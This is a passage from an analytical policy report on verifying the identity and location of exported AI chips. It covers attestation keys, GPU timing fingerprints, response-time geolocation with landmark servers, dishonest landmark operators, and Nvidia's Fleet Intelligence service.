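Petrie and Aarne discuss a closely related problem with confidential data. They write that if someone tampers with a device, others need to know so that nobody uses it again. They suggest that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate when a signal fails to arrive. This would help if the enclosure detected the intrusion, but not if the key leaked at the factory, because chip 4471 would be undamaged and would keep sending the signal.

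A machine without an internet connection can check attestations against a local key table, but the table will still list a withdrawn key until somebody brings an updated copy. Until then, someone who stole the key can use it to pass that machine's checks.

If a chip's key leaked at the factory, an honest owner would have a working chip with no valid identity. The chip could generate a new key, but someone would have to certify it and make sure the request came from the real chip. Keys from physically unclonable functions may be harder to replace. According to *Research Directions*, the type used commercially to generate keys has very few inputs and outputs, which could leave few spare keys.

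Revocation is also a poor remedy for a weakness that affects every processor of a given design. Revoking only the keys that researchers are known to have extracted wouldn't protect the others, and revoking every key for that design would disable attestation for every honest customer. It is unclear whether a vendor that considers physical attacks out of scope would revoke a key because of such an attack.

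### Identifying a chip by its behaviour

Tee and Happel propose to identify AI GPUs in location checks without a stored key, using small differences between chips of the same design. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already distinguished otherwise identical devices by small speed differences inside their graphics processors, to show how websites could track visitors.

1. Before a chip is sold, someone runs a fingerprinting program on it with many random numbers, called seeds, and records the result for each seed.
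2. Later, a trusted server sends the chip a seed that it has not used before.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result.
4. The server compares the result with its record, and uses the time of the reply to limit how far away the chip can be.

The program makes different parts of the GPU race to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The value each part reads depends on when it reaches the counter, and the order of arrival varies from chip to chip. The seed determines which threads take part and how long they wait in each round. A new seed therefore produces a new fingerprint, so the owner can't reuse an old reply.

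Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s accessed through a cloud provider. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of every ten runs served as the record, and the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the closest of all the recorded fingerprints with the same seed, which identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (98.5% to 100%). Their summary describes this as "up to 100%" in small-scale tests.

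The result is promising, but the test was easier than the regulator's task. Tee and Happel asked which of 24 known GPUs matched best, so there was always a match. The regulator needs to know whether a device is chip 4471 or an unrecorded decoy. The server therefore needs a cut-off for rejecting replies, and Tee and Happel don't report how often a decoy would pass or a genuine chip would fail. Fingerprints from the same GPU were generally similar but occasionally varied widely. If the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2%, a check of 10,000 chips would misidentify about 120, and the rate would probably rise as more chips came to resemble each other.

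The method also requires keeping the record of fingerprints secret, because it contains the correct replies to the challenges. A thief who copied it could program a decoy to answer every future challenge as chip 4471. Petrie and Aarne suggest that monitors publish their records of public keys for comparison, which is safe because a public key can't produce signatures. Publishing the fingerprint records would give every owner the answers. Tee and Happel describe the recording step and call the servers trusted, but don't discuss what would happen if somebody stole or altered the record.

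Each seed can be used for only one check, so checking a chip daily for four years would take 1,461 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, as in the test, the factory would need more than nine hours to make the record for each chip. Fewer checks or runs would shorten this time but somewhat reduce security or accuracy.

The record is useful only if the chip keeps behaving the same way. Tee and Happel say that fingerprints still need testing to see whether they survive transport, restarts and temperature changes over a GPU's life. They suggest correcting for predictable changes or recording fingerprints under a range of conditions. If the fingerprints drift anyway, the server will reject honest owners. A looser cut-off would reduce these false alarms but make imitation easier.

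Nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints resist imitation. Tee and Happel state that the scheme is secure only if an adversary can't simulate the GPU quickly enough to answer without it, and that showing this would probably take several rounds of attempted attacks and improvements. There is some reason for doubt, because their program resembles a strong physically unclonable function, meaning one with a very large number of possible challenges. *Research Directions* notes that attackers have used machine learning to predict the responses of such functions, and that researchers have yet to show that the functions are secure.

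An owner who made the program run 1% faster would also gain 29 milliseconds, enough time for light to travel to a point about 4,300 km away and back. That is roughly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing. Tee and Happel recognise that overclocking or better code could give an owner this kind of margin, but they don't report how much the running time varied in their test.

Another proposed defence is a collection of different fingerprinting programs. An adversary who had defeated all the known ones might still fear that the next challenge would use a new one. However, the server can only check a reply if it has a record for that program, so someone would need to have run the program on every chip before sale without the owners learning about it.

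A fingerprint may show that chip 4471 replied, but it can't sign a report about the chip's firmware or workload. A scheme that needs those reports would still depend on the device identity key.

### How closely the analyses examine these parties

The grades below apply to O'Gara and colleagues' discussions of location and secure components, Petrie and Aarne's discussions of hardware, encrypted clusters and threats, and the six trust assumptions in *Research Directions*.

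| Trust assumption | O'Gara and colleagues | Petrie and Aarne | *Research Directions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key generation | Examined | Named only | Examined |
| Certificate authority or key directory | Named only | Named only | Unmentioned |
| Revocation service | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Firmware reference list | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |

O'Gara and colleagues explain what an owner could do with a copied key and recommend generating keys on the device. *Research Directions* proposes physically unclonable functions as a defence against a manufacturer that keeps copies of keys. Petrie and Aarne describe how an enclosure could produce a key, but not who might copy a key during manufacture. The grade they receive for the directory is strict, because they propose a remedy but do not say what a false table would allow someone to do. In Tee and Happel's fingerprinting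 proposal, the record made before sale serves as the key, but they only name it and do not explain it further.

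## How response times bound a chip's location

A valid signature identifies the chip that replied but not its location. One way to locate the chip is to attach a satellite receiver and have the chip report its coordinates. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) compares this method with two others and recommends the least precise of the three, which uses the chip's response time to limit how far away it could be.

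| Source of the position | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip reads external signals such as GPS and reports its coordinates | 3 to 100 m | Researchers built equipment for faking GPS signals for about $200 |
| The chip reports nearby phone masts, wifi networks or internet addresses | 50 to 500 m in most cities | One researcher faked a position for less than $120 |
| Servers at known places time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Depends on a secure and well-placed network of servers |

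Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. The signals may also fail to reach a chip in a metal rack deep inside a data centre. O'Gara and colleagues note that newer services, such as the authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, may be harder to fake. A data centre would have to install antennas to receive them. IAPS also warns that an attacker might be able to record and replay even encrypted signals.

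Response times locate a chip much less precisely, but usually well enough to check which country it is in. The method also probably needs no new hardware on the chip.

### From reply time to distance

Suppose the regulator has a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur. The check would run as follows.

1. The server sends chip 4471 a fresh random number and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device identity key and returns the signature.
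3. The server stops its clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time. An implementation proposal that shares the IAPS report's title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 repetitions. Congestion can only lengthen a trip, so the shortest is the most informative.
5. The server converts this time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle around Kuala Lumpur.
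6. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

If the owner could predict the server's random number, the chip could send its answer before the number arrived and appear closer than it was. The server does all the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

Let *d* be the distance between server and chip, *v* the fastest speed at which a signal could travel, and RTT the measured round-trip time. The outward and return journeys must each take at least *d*/*v*, and the chip needs some time in between to process the message. If *t* is an amount of processing time that the server can safely subtract, then

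*d* ≤ *v* × (RTT − *t*)/2.

This bound holds even if the signal takes longer in one direction than the other. IAPS's formula uses the one-way time, but the server can't measure that without trusting the chip's clock, so in practice the server halves the round-trip time.

Suppose the shortest round trip to chip 4471 takes 12 ms and the server subtracts nothing from that time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 12/2 = 1,200 km from Kuala Lumpur. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,800 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km away and the mainland is farther, so either limit rules out both. But even the smaller circle contains Singapore and Ho Chi Minh City, so the regulator can't conclude that the chip is in Malaysia.

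A second landmark may narrow the area. If a server in Singapore measured a 4 ms round trip, the chip would be within 400 km of Singapore, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. That circle lies entirely inside the one around Kuala Lumpur, so the first measurement would be redundant. The nearest landmark often accounts for most of the narrowing.

### Which speed to assume

The speed of light in a vacuum is the only hard limit on how fast a signal can travel, but using it produces large circles because real internet traffic is much slower. In one example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, travelled 11,050 km through several European cities. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) cites an estimate that internet traffic typically covers distance at four ninths of the speed of light, or about 133 km per millisecond. A verifier who assumes this speed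 gets smaller circles, but a chip with a faster connection could be outside them.

| Assumed speed | Limit from a 12 ms round trip | What could put the chip outside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Typical internet traffic, 133 km per ms | 800 km | A private fibre line with few detours |
| Light in fibre, 200 km per ms | 1,200 km | A fast radio, laser or satellite link |
| Light in a vacuum, 300 km per ms | 1,800 km | No signal of any kind |

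IAPS is concerned about dark fibre, spare cable that a customer can lease for private use. It estimates that a strand from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Such a line would defeat a verifier who assumes typical internet speeds, but not the 200 km limit, which already allows for a perfectly straight cable with no waiting along the way. To beat that limit, the owner would need a medium in which signals travel faster than in ordinary fibre. IAPS thinks this would take much more effort, and that converting the signal between media might cancel the gain. Hollow-core fibre, which carries light at close to its vacuum speed, may make the fibre limit less dependable over time.

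The implementation proposal bases its limit on measurements instead. Landmarks would time messages to one another and fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each response time, with about 95% of the observed distances below it. The other 5% of honest pairs would be farther apart than the curve allows. This makes the curve a good estimate of distance, but an owner with an unusually direct connection could exploit it.

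Assuming the vacuum speed of light would remove this problem, but more honest owners would fail the check. After experiments with real network times, IAPS suggested that a server might fail to clear more than half of the chips that were where they should be. In its case study, with a landmark in Osaka and a chip in Tokyo, a one-way time of 4.665 ms gives a limit of 933 km at fibre speed, and IAPS concludes that the chip is not in China. At vacuum speed the limit would be about 1,400 km, which is just enough to reach Shanghai, so the check could not rule out China. A regulator who wanted certainty would need a landmark closer to Tokyo.

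### Processing time

The server can safely subtract *t* only if no device with the key could sign faster than that. If it subtracts 2 ms from the 12 ms round trip but chip 4471 needs only 0.5 ms to sign, the server calculates a limit of 1,000 km at fibre speed when the correct figure is 1,150 km. A chip 1,100 km away would then appear to be within 1,000 km.

Subtracting too little is much less harmful. With *t* = 0, the limit in this example is 1,200 km, only 50 km looser than it needs to be. A compliant chip near a border might fail the check, but a smuggled chip is no more likely to pass. Subtracting nothing is therefore a sensible default for a quick signature.

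Using response times to bound a chip's location wouldn't work with Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program, because the server would have to subtract nearly all of the program's 2.9-second running time. At fibre speed, each millisecond of error in the subtracted time would change the distance limit by 100 km.

### Adding delay

An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the physical limit allows. If a signed reply reaches the server 1 ms after the request, the key must be within 150 km of the server, because no change to the network can make signals travel faster than light in a vacuum. If the reply takes 100 ms, the key could be anywhere within 15,000 km, including right beside the server. Response times are therefore much stronger evidence that a chip is near a landmark than of where a distant chip is.

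IAPS distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the easier task of confirming that it is outside a restricted country. For the easier task, the regulator can set a maximum reply time. A server in Kuala Lumpur, for example, could clear any chip that answered within about 12.5 ms, since a signal could not reach Hainan and return in that time. It could not clear a chip that took longer to answer, though that chip might still be in Malaysia.

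Estimates for distant chips are easier to manipulate. An owner who delays replies to some landmarks more than others can shift the chip's apparent position. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which this moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. It considers a uniform delay easier to arrange and almost as useful for most smugglers. If chip 4471 were registered in Gdansk but installed in Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, a slight delay would make both cities plausible. IAPS also lists attacks that shorten delays or take over landmark servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could report false times directly.

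An added delay may attract attention because it widens the range of possible locations. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that an implausibly large range could itself be a red flag. But slow replies also have innocent causes. According to IAPS, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. Under the implementation proposal, a chip would therefore be flagged only after suspicious readings over hours or days. This would filter out temporary congestion, but chips in an honest data centre with a permanently indirect connection would still appear suspicious until someone investigated.

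A registry of expected locations would make cheating harder. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend combining one with dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries. A smuggler in Shanghai would then gain little from chips registered in Malaysia, because their replies would take too long to reach a server there.

### Locating the key

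The test locates whichever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. With a copy of chip 4471's key, a small device in Kuala Lumpur could answer within a few milliseconds while the chip trained models in Shanghai. Adding landmarks would only locate that device more precisely.

Without the key, the decoy would have to forward each challenge to the real chip and wait for the signature. Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, so forwarding would add at least 25 ms, and the chip would miss the 12.5 ms deadline. A signed reply therefore resists simple forwarding, unlike an ordinary ping, which any computer, including the decoy, can answer.

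IAPS therefore requires each chip to have a unique secret key, protected storage for it, and a restricted interface between the key and the rest of the chip. It also requires software to communicate with the landmarks, a source of time, and a secure landmark network with fast connections. IAPS thinks the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips could probably provide the key functions after a firmware update. It leaves the detailed cryptographic design to future work.

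The link between key and chip also depends on the rest of the server. Most GPUs can't run the exchange, so the server's main processor has to run it for them. The implementation proposal says that this processor should only pass on messages the GPU has signed, and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. A decoy with copied credentials could respond as fast as the real chip, whereas using the credentials remotely would add a forwarding delay. In the AI Frontiers article, James Petrie notes that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove.

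Even a correct result leaves two gaps. A chip must be installed, powered and online to answer, so the method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. A customer in China could also rent chip 4471 over the internet, and the location check wouldn't reveal it because the chip wouldn't move. The implementation proposal places such use outside its scope.

### How accurate the measurements have been

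The most detailed published error rates come from tests on ordinary computers. In April 2013, Abdou and colleagues tested their method, Client Presence Verification, on 80 machines in the United States and Canada. In each trial, three machines acted as verifiers at the corners of a triangle, and a fourth claimed to be at its centre. The verifiers converted delays into distances and used these to compare areas. If the fourth machine is inside the triangle, lines from it to the corners form three smaller triangles whose areas add up to that of the whole, but if it is outside, they add up to more.

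The experiment ran 2,447 trials of 600 measurement rounds each, using 34 triangles that ranged from the size of Maryland to almost the size of Spain. The claim was true in 146 trials and false in the other 2,301.

| Result after 600 rounds | All trials | Without honest machines close to an edge |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected | 13% | 2% |
| False claims accepted | 7.3% | 1% |

The verifiers rejected 97% of false claims (1,749 of 1,803) when the machine was more than 200 km from its claimed location, but they were considerably less reliable at shorter distances. This weakness matters for export controls because a data centre may be close to a border.

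These figures are probably optimistic. Abdou and colleagues used the machines' true locations to choose the best acceptance thresholds for each triangle, then reported the error rates at those thresholds. The dishonest machines did nothing except claim a false location, so the experiment measured how well the method copes with ordinary network noise. For deliberate delays, they relied on a geometric proof that adding delay can't make a machine outside the triangle appear to be inside it.

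The paper also shows how added delay can make a machine seem closer when the calculation is more elaborate. Internet messages often take longer in one direction than in the other. For 13% of the pairs of machines, the faster direction took less than half as long as the slower one. To estimate the faster direction, the verifiers measured combined delays and solved for the separate ones. Suppose the delays from a machine to three verifiers are *a*, *b* and *c*, and the measurements give *a* + *b* = 7, *a* + *c* = 8 and *b* + *c* = 9. Then *a* = 3. If the machine holds back a message so that the last sum rises to 13, the solution becomes *a* = 1, and the machine seems closer to the first verifier. The triangle test is designed to withstand this trick. The trick can't work against the simple round-trip limit, because added delay always makes the circle larger.

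Published results for AI chips are scarcer. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 but give no measurements. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters, says only that Nvidia's own system has accuracy comparable to that of other internet-based location services.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) report distances for rented Nvidia GPUs. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement devices, to time connections to the machines containing the chips. For a B200, a recent data-centre chip, the shortest round trip took 0.79 ms, so the machine could be at most 79 km from the nearest device. Combining 168 measurements placed it within 44 km of the declared data centre. For an older V100, the nearest usable device gave a limit of 298 km, and the combined result was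 within 270 km of the declared site. Both tests rejected all 11 decoy locations.

Landmark placement made a large difference. In a cruder test, Alpay and Alpay measured response times from a rented machine to 30 reference points, and the tightest resulting circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The machine was supposedly in Sofia, but the timings couldn't rule out Reykjavik.

The better results show that fibre-speed limits can identify a region when a landmark is close. These results are weaker evidence about signed replies from chips, because Alpay and Alpay timed an open network port on the host machine. They propose linking this measurement to the GPU through a fingerprint of its internal timing, which a substitute GPU elsewhere should not be able to reproduce. However, they measured the fingerprint separately from the network times, so a host near the landmarks could answer the timing test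 while a GPU in another country produced the fingerprint. A certificate containing both results would not reveal that the host and GPU were in different places.

### Grades for speed, processing time and path

| Trust assumption | IAPS | Implementation proposal | Avellar and Grunewald | Alpay and Alpay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal travels faster than the assumed speed | Examined | Examined | Examined | Named only |
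| The chip's processing time | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| The network path | Examined | Examined | Examined | Examined |

IAPS covers signal speed in the most detail. It discusses faster links, offers the speed of light in a vacuum as a fallback limit, and reports how many more checks would fail under that limit. The implementation proposal relies on secondary evidence, such as records of the route a message took, to detect unusually fast connections. Alpay and Alpay call their fibre speed conservative and argue that a host can't reduce the round trip below the true travel time, but they don't consider a host whose signals travel faster than light does in fibre.

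All four papers discuss indirect routes or deliberate delays and suggest responses, such as denser landmarks or repeated measurements. None discusses how long the chip takes to sign, but this does little harm at present because none of their distance calculations subtracts signing time. The omission would become serious if a designer subtracted a typical signing time to clear more honest chips, because an owner with faster hardware could then make a chip appear closer than it was.

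## Who runs the reference servers and the reporting software

The operator of a landmark server can record a false response time, although the owner of chip 4471 can't make a reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The chip's signature proves that it answered a particular challenge, but only the server measures how long the answer took. If the chip were in Shanghai, a dishonest operator in Kuala Lumpur could receive a genuine signature after 60 ms, record 2 ms, and so place the chip within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur.

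### Renting a landmark

The implementation proposal for timing-based location checks lists no author or date, but it cites the CNAS working paper of 11 December 2024, so it must be later. It draws on interviews with seven professors and says they did not write it. The proposal divides the work into seven steps: deploy the landmarks, calibrate them, configure the chip owner's network, authenticate the chip, measure the delays, estimate the location, and repeat the measurements before drawing conclusions. It says that landmarks need verifiable locations and secure timestamps, and suggests renting them from cloud providers to reduce costs.

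Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100 chips used Google's cloud instead, so renting may be cheaper. Renting also adds the cloud provider to the parties a regulator has to trust.

A tenant normally learns a rented server's location from the provider, which can also move the tenant's software to another machine. The proposal does not specify who would certify the location. If a landmark server listed in Kuala Lumpur were really in Shanghai, a smuggled chip next to it would answer in under a millisecond and appear to be in Malaysia. Other landmarks could detect this, because a server in Kuala Lumpur can't get a reply from Shanghai in less than 25 ms. This check works only if the neighbouring landmarks are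 trustworthy and the regulator already knows where they are. Inspectors could confirm the locations by visiting a few hundred sites, but a visit wouldn't prove that the provider would keep running the landmark on the same machine.

The server's clock has to count milliseconds correctly, though it doesn't need to show the right time of day. If it ran at half speed, every measured time and distance limit would be half the true value. On a rented virtual machine, the provider's software can influence the clock that the tenant sees. The proposal suggests running landmarks inside trusted execution environments and using remote attestation to show that nobody has changed the measurement program. This wouldn't establish where the server is or whether its clock is accurate. The cloud provider also has the kind of physical access that researchers have used since 2025 to extract attestation keys.

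Landmarks sign their distance estimates before sharing them. Anyone who stole a landmark's signing key could forge its estimates without tampering with its server. The proposal doesn't explain where operators should keep the key, who certifies it, or how the other landmarks would learn that it had been stolen.

Chips also need a way to verify that landmarks are genuine, especially if a chip slows itself down after failing a check. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus describes how the owner of a private data centre could impersonate Google's servers so that a chip wrongly registers one as only 5 ms away. He recommends authenticating the network traffic. The chip would then need a trustworthy list of landmark keys, and somebody would have to update it.

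Operators also have to repeat the calibration as networks change, because it produces the curve that converts times into distances. A curve that underestimates distances could let a chip pass after it has left the country, while one that overestimates them would fail honest owners. Whoever maintains the curve can therefore shift the results for every chip without altering the measurements.

The proposal would place landmarks in countries that legally import many AI chips, with especially dense coverage near restricted countries. It gives Taiwan and South Korea as examples. Each server is subject to the laws of its host country, whose government could order a data-centre operator to hand over a signing key or to report short times for chips that had already left. The government might want to do so if local companies profited from re-exporting chips. The United States could put similar pressure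 on an American cloud provider, and that possibility might worry an importing country. The proposal's threat model includes attackers with the resources of a state, but the proposal doesn't discuss what a government could achieve by legal order.

### Checking a location when some landmarks lie

The proposal relies on a protocol described in *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) to protect against compromised landmarks. They developed it at Witness Chain, a blockchain company, for networks whose members may earn rewards for being in a particular place and so have a reason to lie about where they are. "BFT" stands for "Byzantine Fortified Trigonometry". Engineers call participants Byzantine if they may behave in any way, including lying and colluding. The landmarks in this protocol report their own locations, which nobody has verified.

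Suppose a chip claims to be in Kuala Lumpur. For each direction, the protocol works out how far from the claimed place the chip could be, given one landmark's measurement. Let *D* be the distance from the landmark to the claimed place, and *M* the maximum distance from the landmark to the chip. Let *α* be the angle between the chosen direction and a line running from the landmark through the claimed place. The chip can be at most

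*R* = √(*M*² − *D*² sin² *α*) − *D* cos *α*

from the claimed place in that direction. A landmark in Singapore is about 310 km from Kuala Lumpur. If its measurement puts the chip no more than 400 km from Singapore, the chip can be at most 90 km from Kuala Lumpur in the direction away from Singapore (*α* = 0°), but up to 710 km away in the opposite direction (*α* = 180°). A landmark on the other side of Kuala Lumpur could tighten the second limit.

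If every landmark is honest, the smallest *R* in each direction is the best limit. But a landmark whose operator wants to help a smuggler will also report a small value, so the protocol discards a fixed number of the smallest values in each direction and uses the next one. With ten landmarks and an allowance for three dishonest ones, it uses the fourth smallest. Suppose the chip is in Shanghai, and three landmarks falsely report that it is within 50 km of Kuala Lumpur. The fourth value comes from an honest landmark, so in the direction of Shanghai it is at least 3,750 km. If a fourth landmark makes the same false report, the limit falls to 50 km, and the result doesn't show that more than three landmarks were dishonest.

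Sheng and colleagues prove that the chip can't be farther from its claimed location than the distance the protocol outputs, which is the largest limit over all directions. The proof requires that the number of dishonest landmarks stay within the protocol's allowance and that honest landmarks never underestimate a distance. The second condition depends on calibration, and a private line faster than any connection in the calibration data could break it even if every landmark were honest.

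Sheng and colleagues propose calibrating either with a pool of trusted servers or by having the landmarks measure one another. In the second method, a dishonest landmark can distort the curve by claiming to be farther away than it is, so the protocol discards the measurements with the highest ratio of distance to delay. If there are more dishonest landmarks than the protocol allows for, some false measurements remain and affect the curve. If there are fewer, the protocol may discard real measurements of fast connections, which makes the distance limits too short. Sheng and colleagues add a correction factor for this, set at 1.2 in their example.

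They report that accuracy stays above 95% when some landmarks exaggerate their distances, as long as most are honest. This figure comes from simulations of the calibration stage and measures how closely the protocol recovers the true relation between delay and distance, not the proportion of machines the system located correctly. To measure that proportion, they tested 450 ordinary machines in the United States, with the following results.

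| Number of landmarks | Machines confirmed within 100 km of their claimed location | Machines confirmed within 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | About 20% | About 80% |
| 37 | About 25% | About 85% |
| 450 | About 45% | About 95% |

The implementation proposal cites this work as evidence of accuracy within about 100 km, but even the largest network achieved that for fewer than half the machines. The test machines also couldn't run the signing software, so the landmarks timed ordinary pings instead.

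Sheng and colleagues tested false location claims using 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico that were presented as being in the mainland United States. A cut-off of 1,000 km rejected all the false claims, along with 5% of the true ones when there were 450 landmarks. A cut-off of 1,500 km rejected only 2% of the true claims but accepted a tenth of the false ones. Neither cut-off would be much use for telling Taiwan from mainland China, since the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest.

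Allowing for dishonest landmarks makes the results worse because the protocol has to discard more data. Sheng and colleagues conclude that their system withstands up to 2% dishonest landmarks, or nine servers in a network of 450, with an error rate of 12%. They suggest that 10% might be tolerable if the protocol ignores a 60-degree sector around the direction in which it is least certain, but the system would then provide no limit for a chip that had moved in that direction.

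The analysis also assumes that the dishonest landmarks are scattered at random, which is unlikely for rented servers. Sheng and colleagues placed their 37 landmarks with four hosting companies, so at least one company hosted ten or more, over a quarter of the network. A government has jurisdiction over every landmark in its country, and those landmarks, being nearby, matter most for checking the chips there.

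Although the landmarks need not trust one another, the working system has a central coordinator, a program that keeps the list of active landmarks, collects their measurements and calculates the answer. Sheng and colleagues describe the coordinator's job but not what an intruder could do with the program. Outsiders could repeat the calculation from the signed measurements, but only if the coordinator had not left any out.

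### One company or several rivals

A single company could set up a landmark network quickly and repair it without negotiating with anyone. It could also falsify every result, and discarding the most suspicious measurements wouldn't help if the same company had produced all of them.

Suppose instead that five organisations that distrust one another each run a landmark near Kuala Lumpur, and the regulator clears a chip if at least three of them report a fast enough reply. A smuggler would need three operators to lie, and so would a competitor trying to make an honest owner fail. If one fast reply were enough, a single corrupt operator could clear any chip, and if all five had to agree, a single operator could block every honest owner.

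The five operators would have to be independent in practice. If they all rented servers from the same cloud provider, that provider could falsify all five results. They would also need to agree on a calibration curve and a way to confirm one another's positions. Privacy might be harder to settle. Under the implementation proposal, the first landmark to contact a chip passes the chip's network address to the others, so every operator would gradually build a list of the region's AI chip addresses. A cloud company might reasonably object to a foreign government having that list.

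### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia alone runs the service already in commercial use, Fleet Intelligence. The company introduced it in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring the health of data-centre GPUs, and made it generally available in May 2026 at no charge. According to Nvidia's launch post, customers install a program called an agent on their servers, and the agent sends data on temperature, power use, faults and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code and says the agent can't change a machine's settings.

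On newer GPUs, the agent also collects signed measurements from the chip, daily or on demand. Another Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. According to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, customers can download the results in a report, which Nvidia will sign on request. Nvidia also makes the chip, provides the root of trust behind the chip's certificate and maintains the reference values.

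This attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so for the older H100, Nvidia has to rely more heavily on software running on the customer's server. Transformer, citing the New York Times, says vendors have sold H100s openly at a market in Shenzhen.

Nvidia has published little about how it determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions server data as well as communication delays, but doesn't give the number of timing servers, their locations or the assumed signal speed. It is also unclear whether the GPU signs the message that Nvidia times. If it doesn't, another machine could answer in its place. Since version 1.4.1, the agent has also assigned machines to "compute zones", which group machines at the same site, but the release notes don't explain how Nvidia checks a zone against the measured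 delays.

Neither the launch post nor the release notes contains a threat model. This is understandable for fleet monitoring, because a customer has no reason to deceive a service that warns it about overheating. In an export audit, however, the customer may be a suspect, and it controls the server, the operating system and the network. Customers can use the published source code to confirm what the agent sends, but a dishonest one could run a modified copy. The attestation Nvidia describes covers the GPU, not the agent. When Nvidia introduced the service, it repeated its denial that its GPUs contain backdoors. This may reassure customers who distrust Nvidia, but a regulator would still not know how the service would cope with a dishonest customer.

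On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and will verify which chips a provider has, and where, for US Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* had raised the concern that smugglers could decline to install the original version, which the requirement partly addresses. But a shell company that claimed to be buying chips for its own use might still fall outside the rule.

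TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable and no details of the geographic checks. It adds that the number of GPUs shows how widely customers have adopted the tool, but not how well it would detect diversion. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also has not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties.

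### When a chip stops answering

A landmark can't distinguish a chip in a warehouse from a chip in a broken server or one on its way to China, because none of them responds. Network settings can also block communication. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide includes a check for whether a firewall is blocking the agent from reaching the service.

The implementation proposal would require owners to let landmark traffic through their firewalls and to report when they resell or retire a chip. It suggests asking internet providers about suspicious readings before a formal investigation. But it doesn't specify how long a chip may go without communicating or which organisation would investigate.

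Fleet Intelligence treats a machine that stops reporting mainly as a maintenance problem. It records when each machine last made contact, and customers can set it to automatically remove machines that have been offline for a certain period. It logs these removals and still lists the machines in inventory reports, so a customer couldn't use this option to erase a missing chip entirely. However, the release notes describe no alert to a regulator.

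Investigating every silent chip could take a lot of work. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs were offline on a given day, nearly all for innocent reasons, there would be 1,000 chips to explain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the chip-tracking bill now before Congress would create work for ten full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. They would write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Even if they only investigated silent chips, each would have 100 to explain. Grouping the chips by site would reduce the number of cases, but a smuggler could hide a few missing chips among a site's routine failures.

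Nvidia would probably have to investigate first. The bill would require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, so Nvidia would have to report its own customers. In October 2026, the company told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion of controlled US products was insignificant, according to Infobae. Given that view and its interest in protecting sales, Nvidia may want strong evidence before it reports a suspicion.

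The grades below apply to the implementation proposal, *BFT-PoLoc*, and Nvidia's launch post and release notes.

| Trust assumption | Implementation proposal | Sheng and colleagues | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landmark's stated location | Named only | Examined | Unmentioned |
| The times that a landmark reports | Examined | Examined | Unmentioned |
| The landmark's signing key | Named only | Named only | Unmentioned |
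| Calibration | Named only | Examined | Unmentioned |
| The service that combines the results | Unmentioned | Named only | Named only |
| The host government | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Whoever investigates a silent chip | Named only | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |

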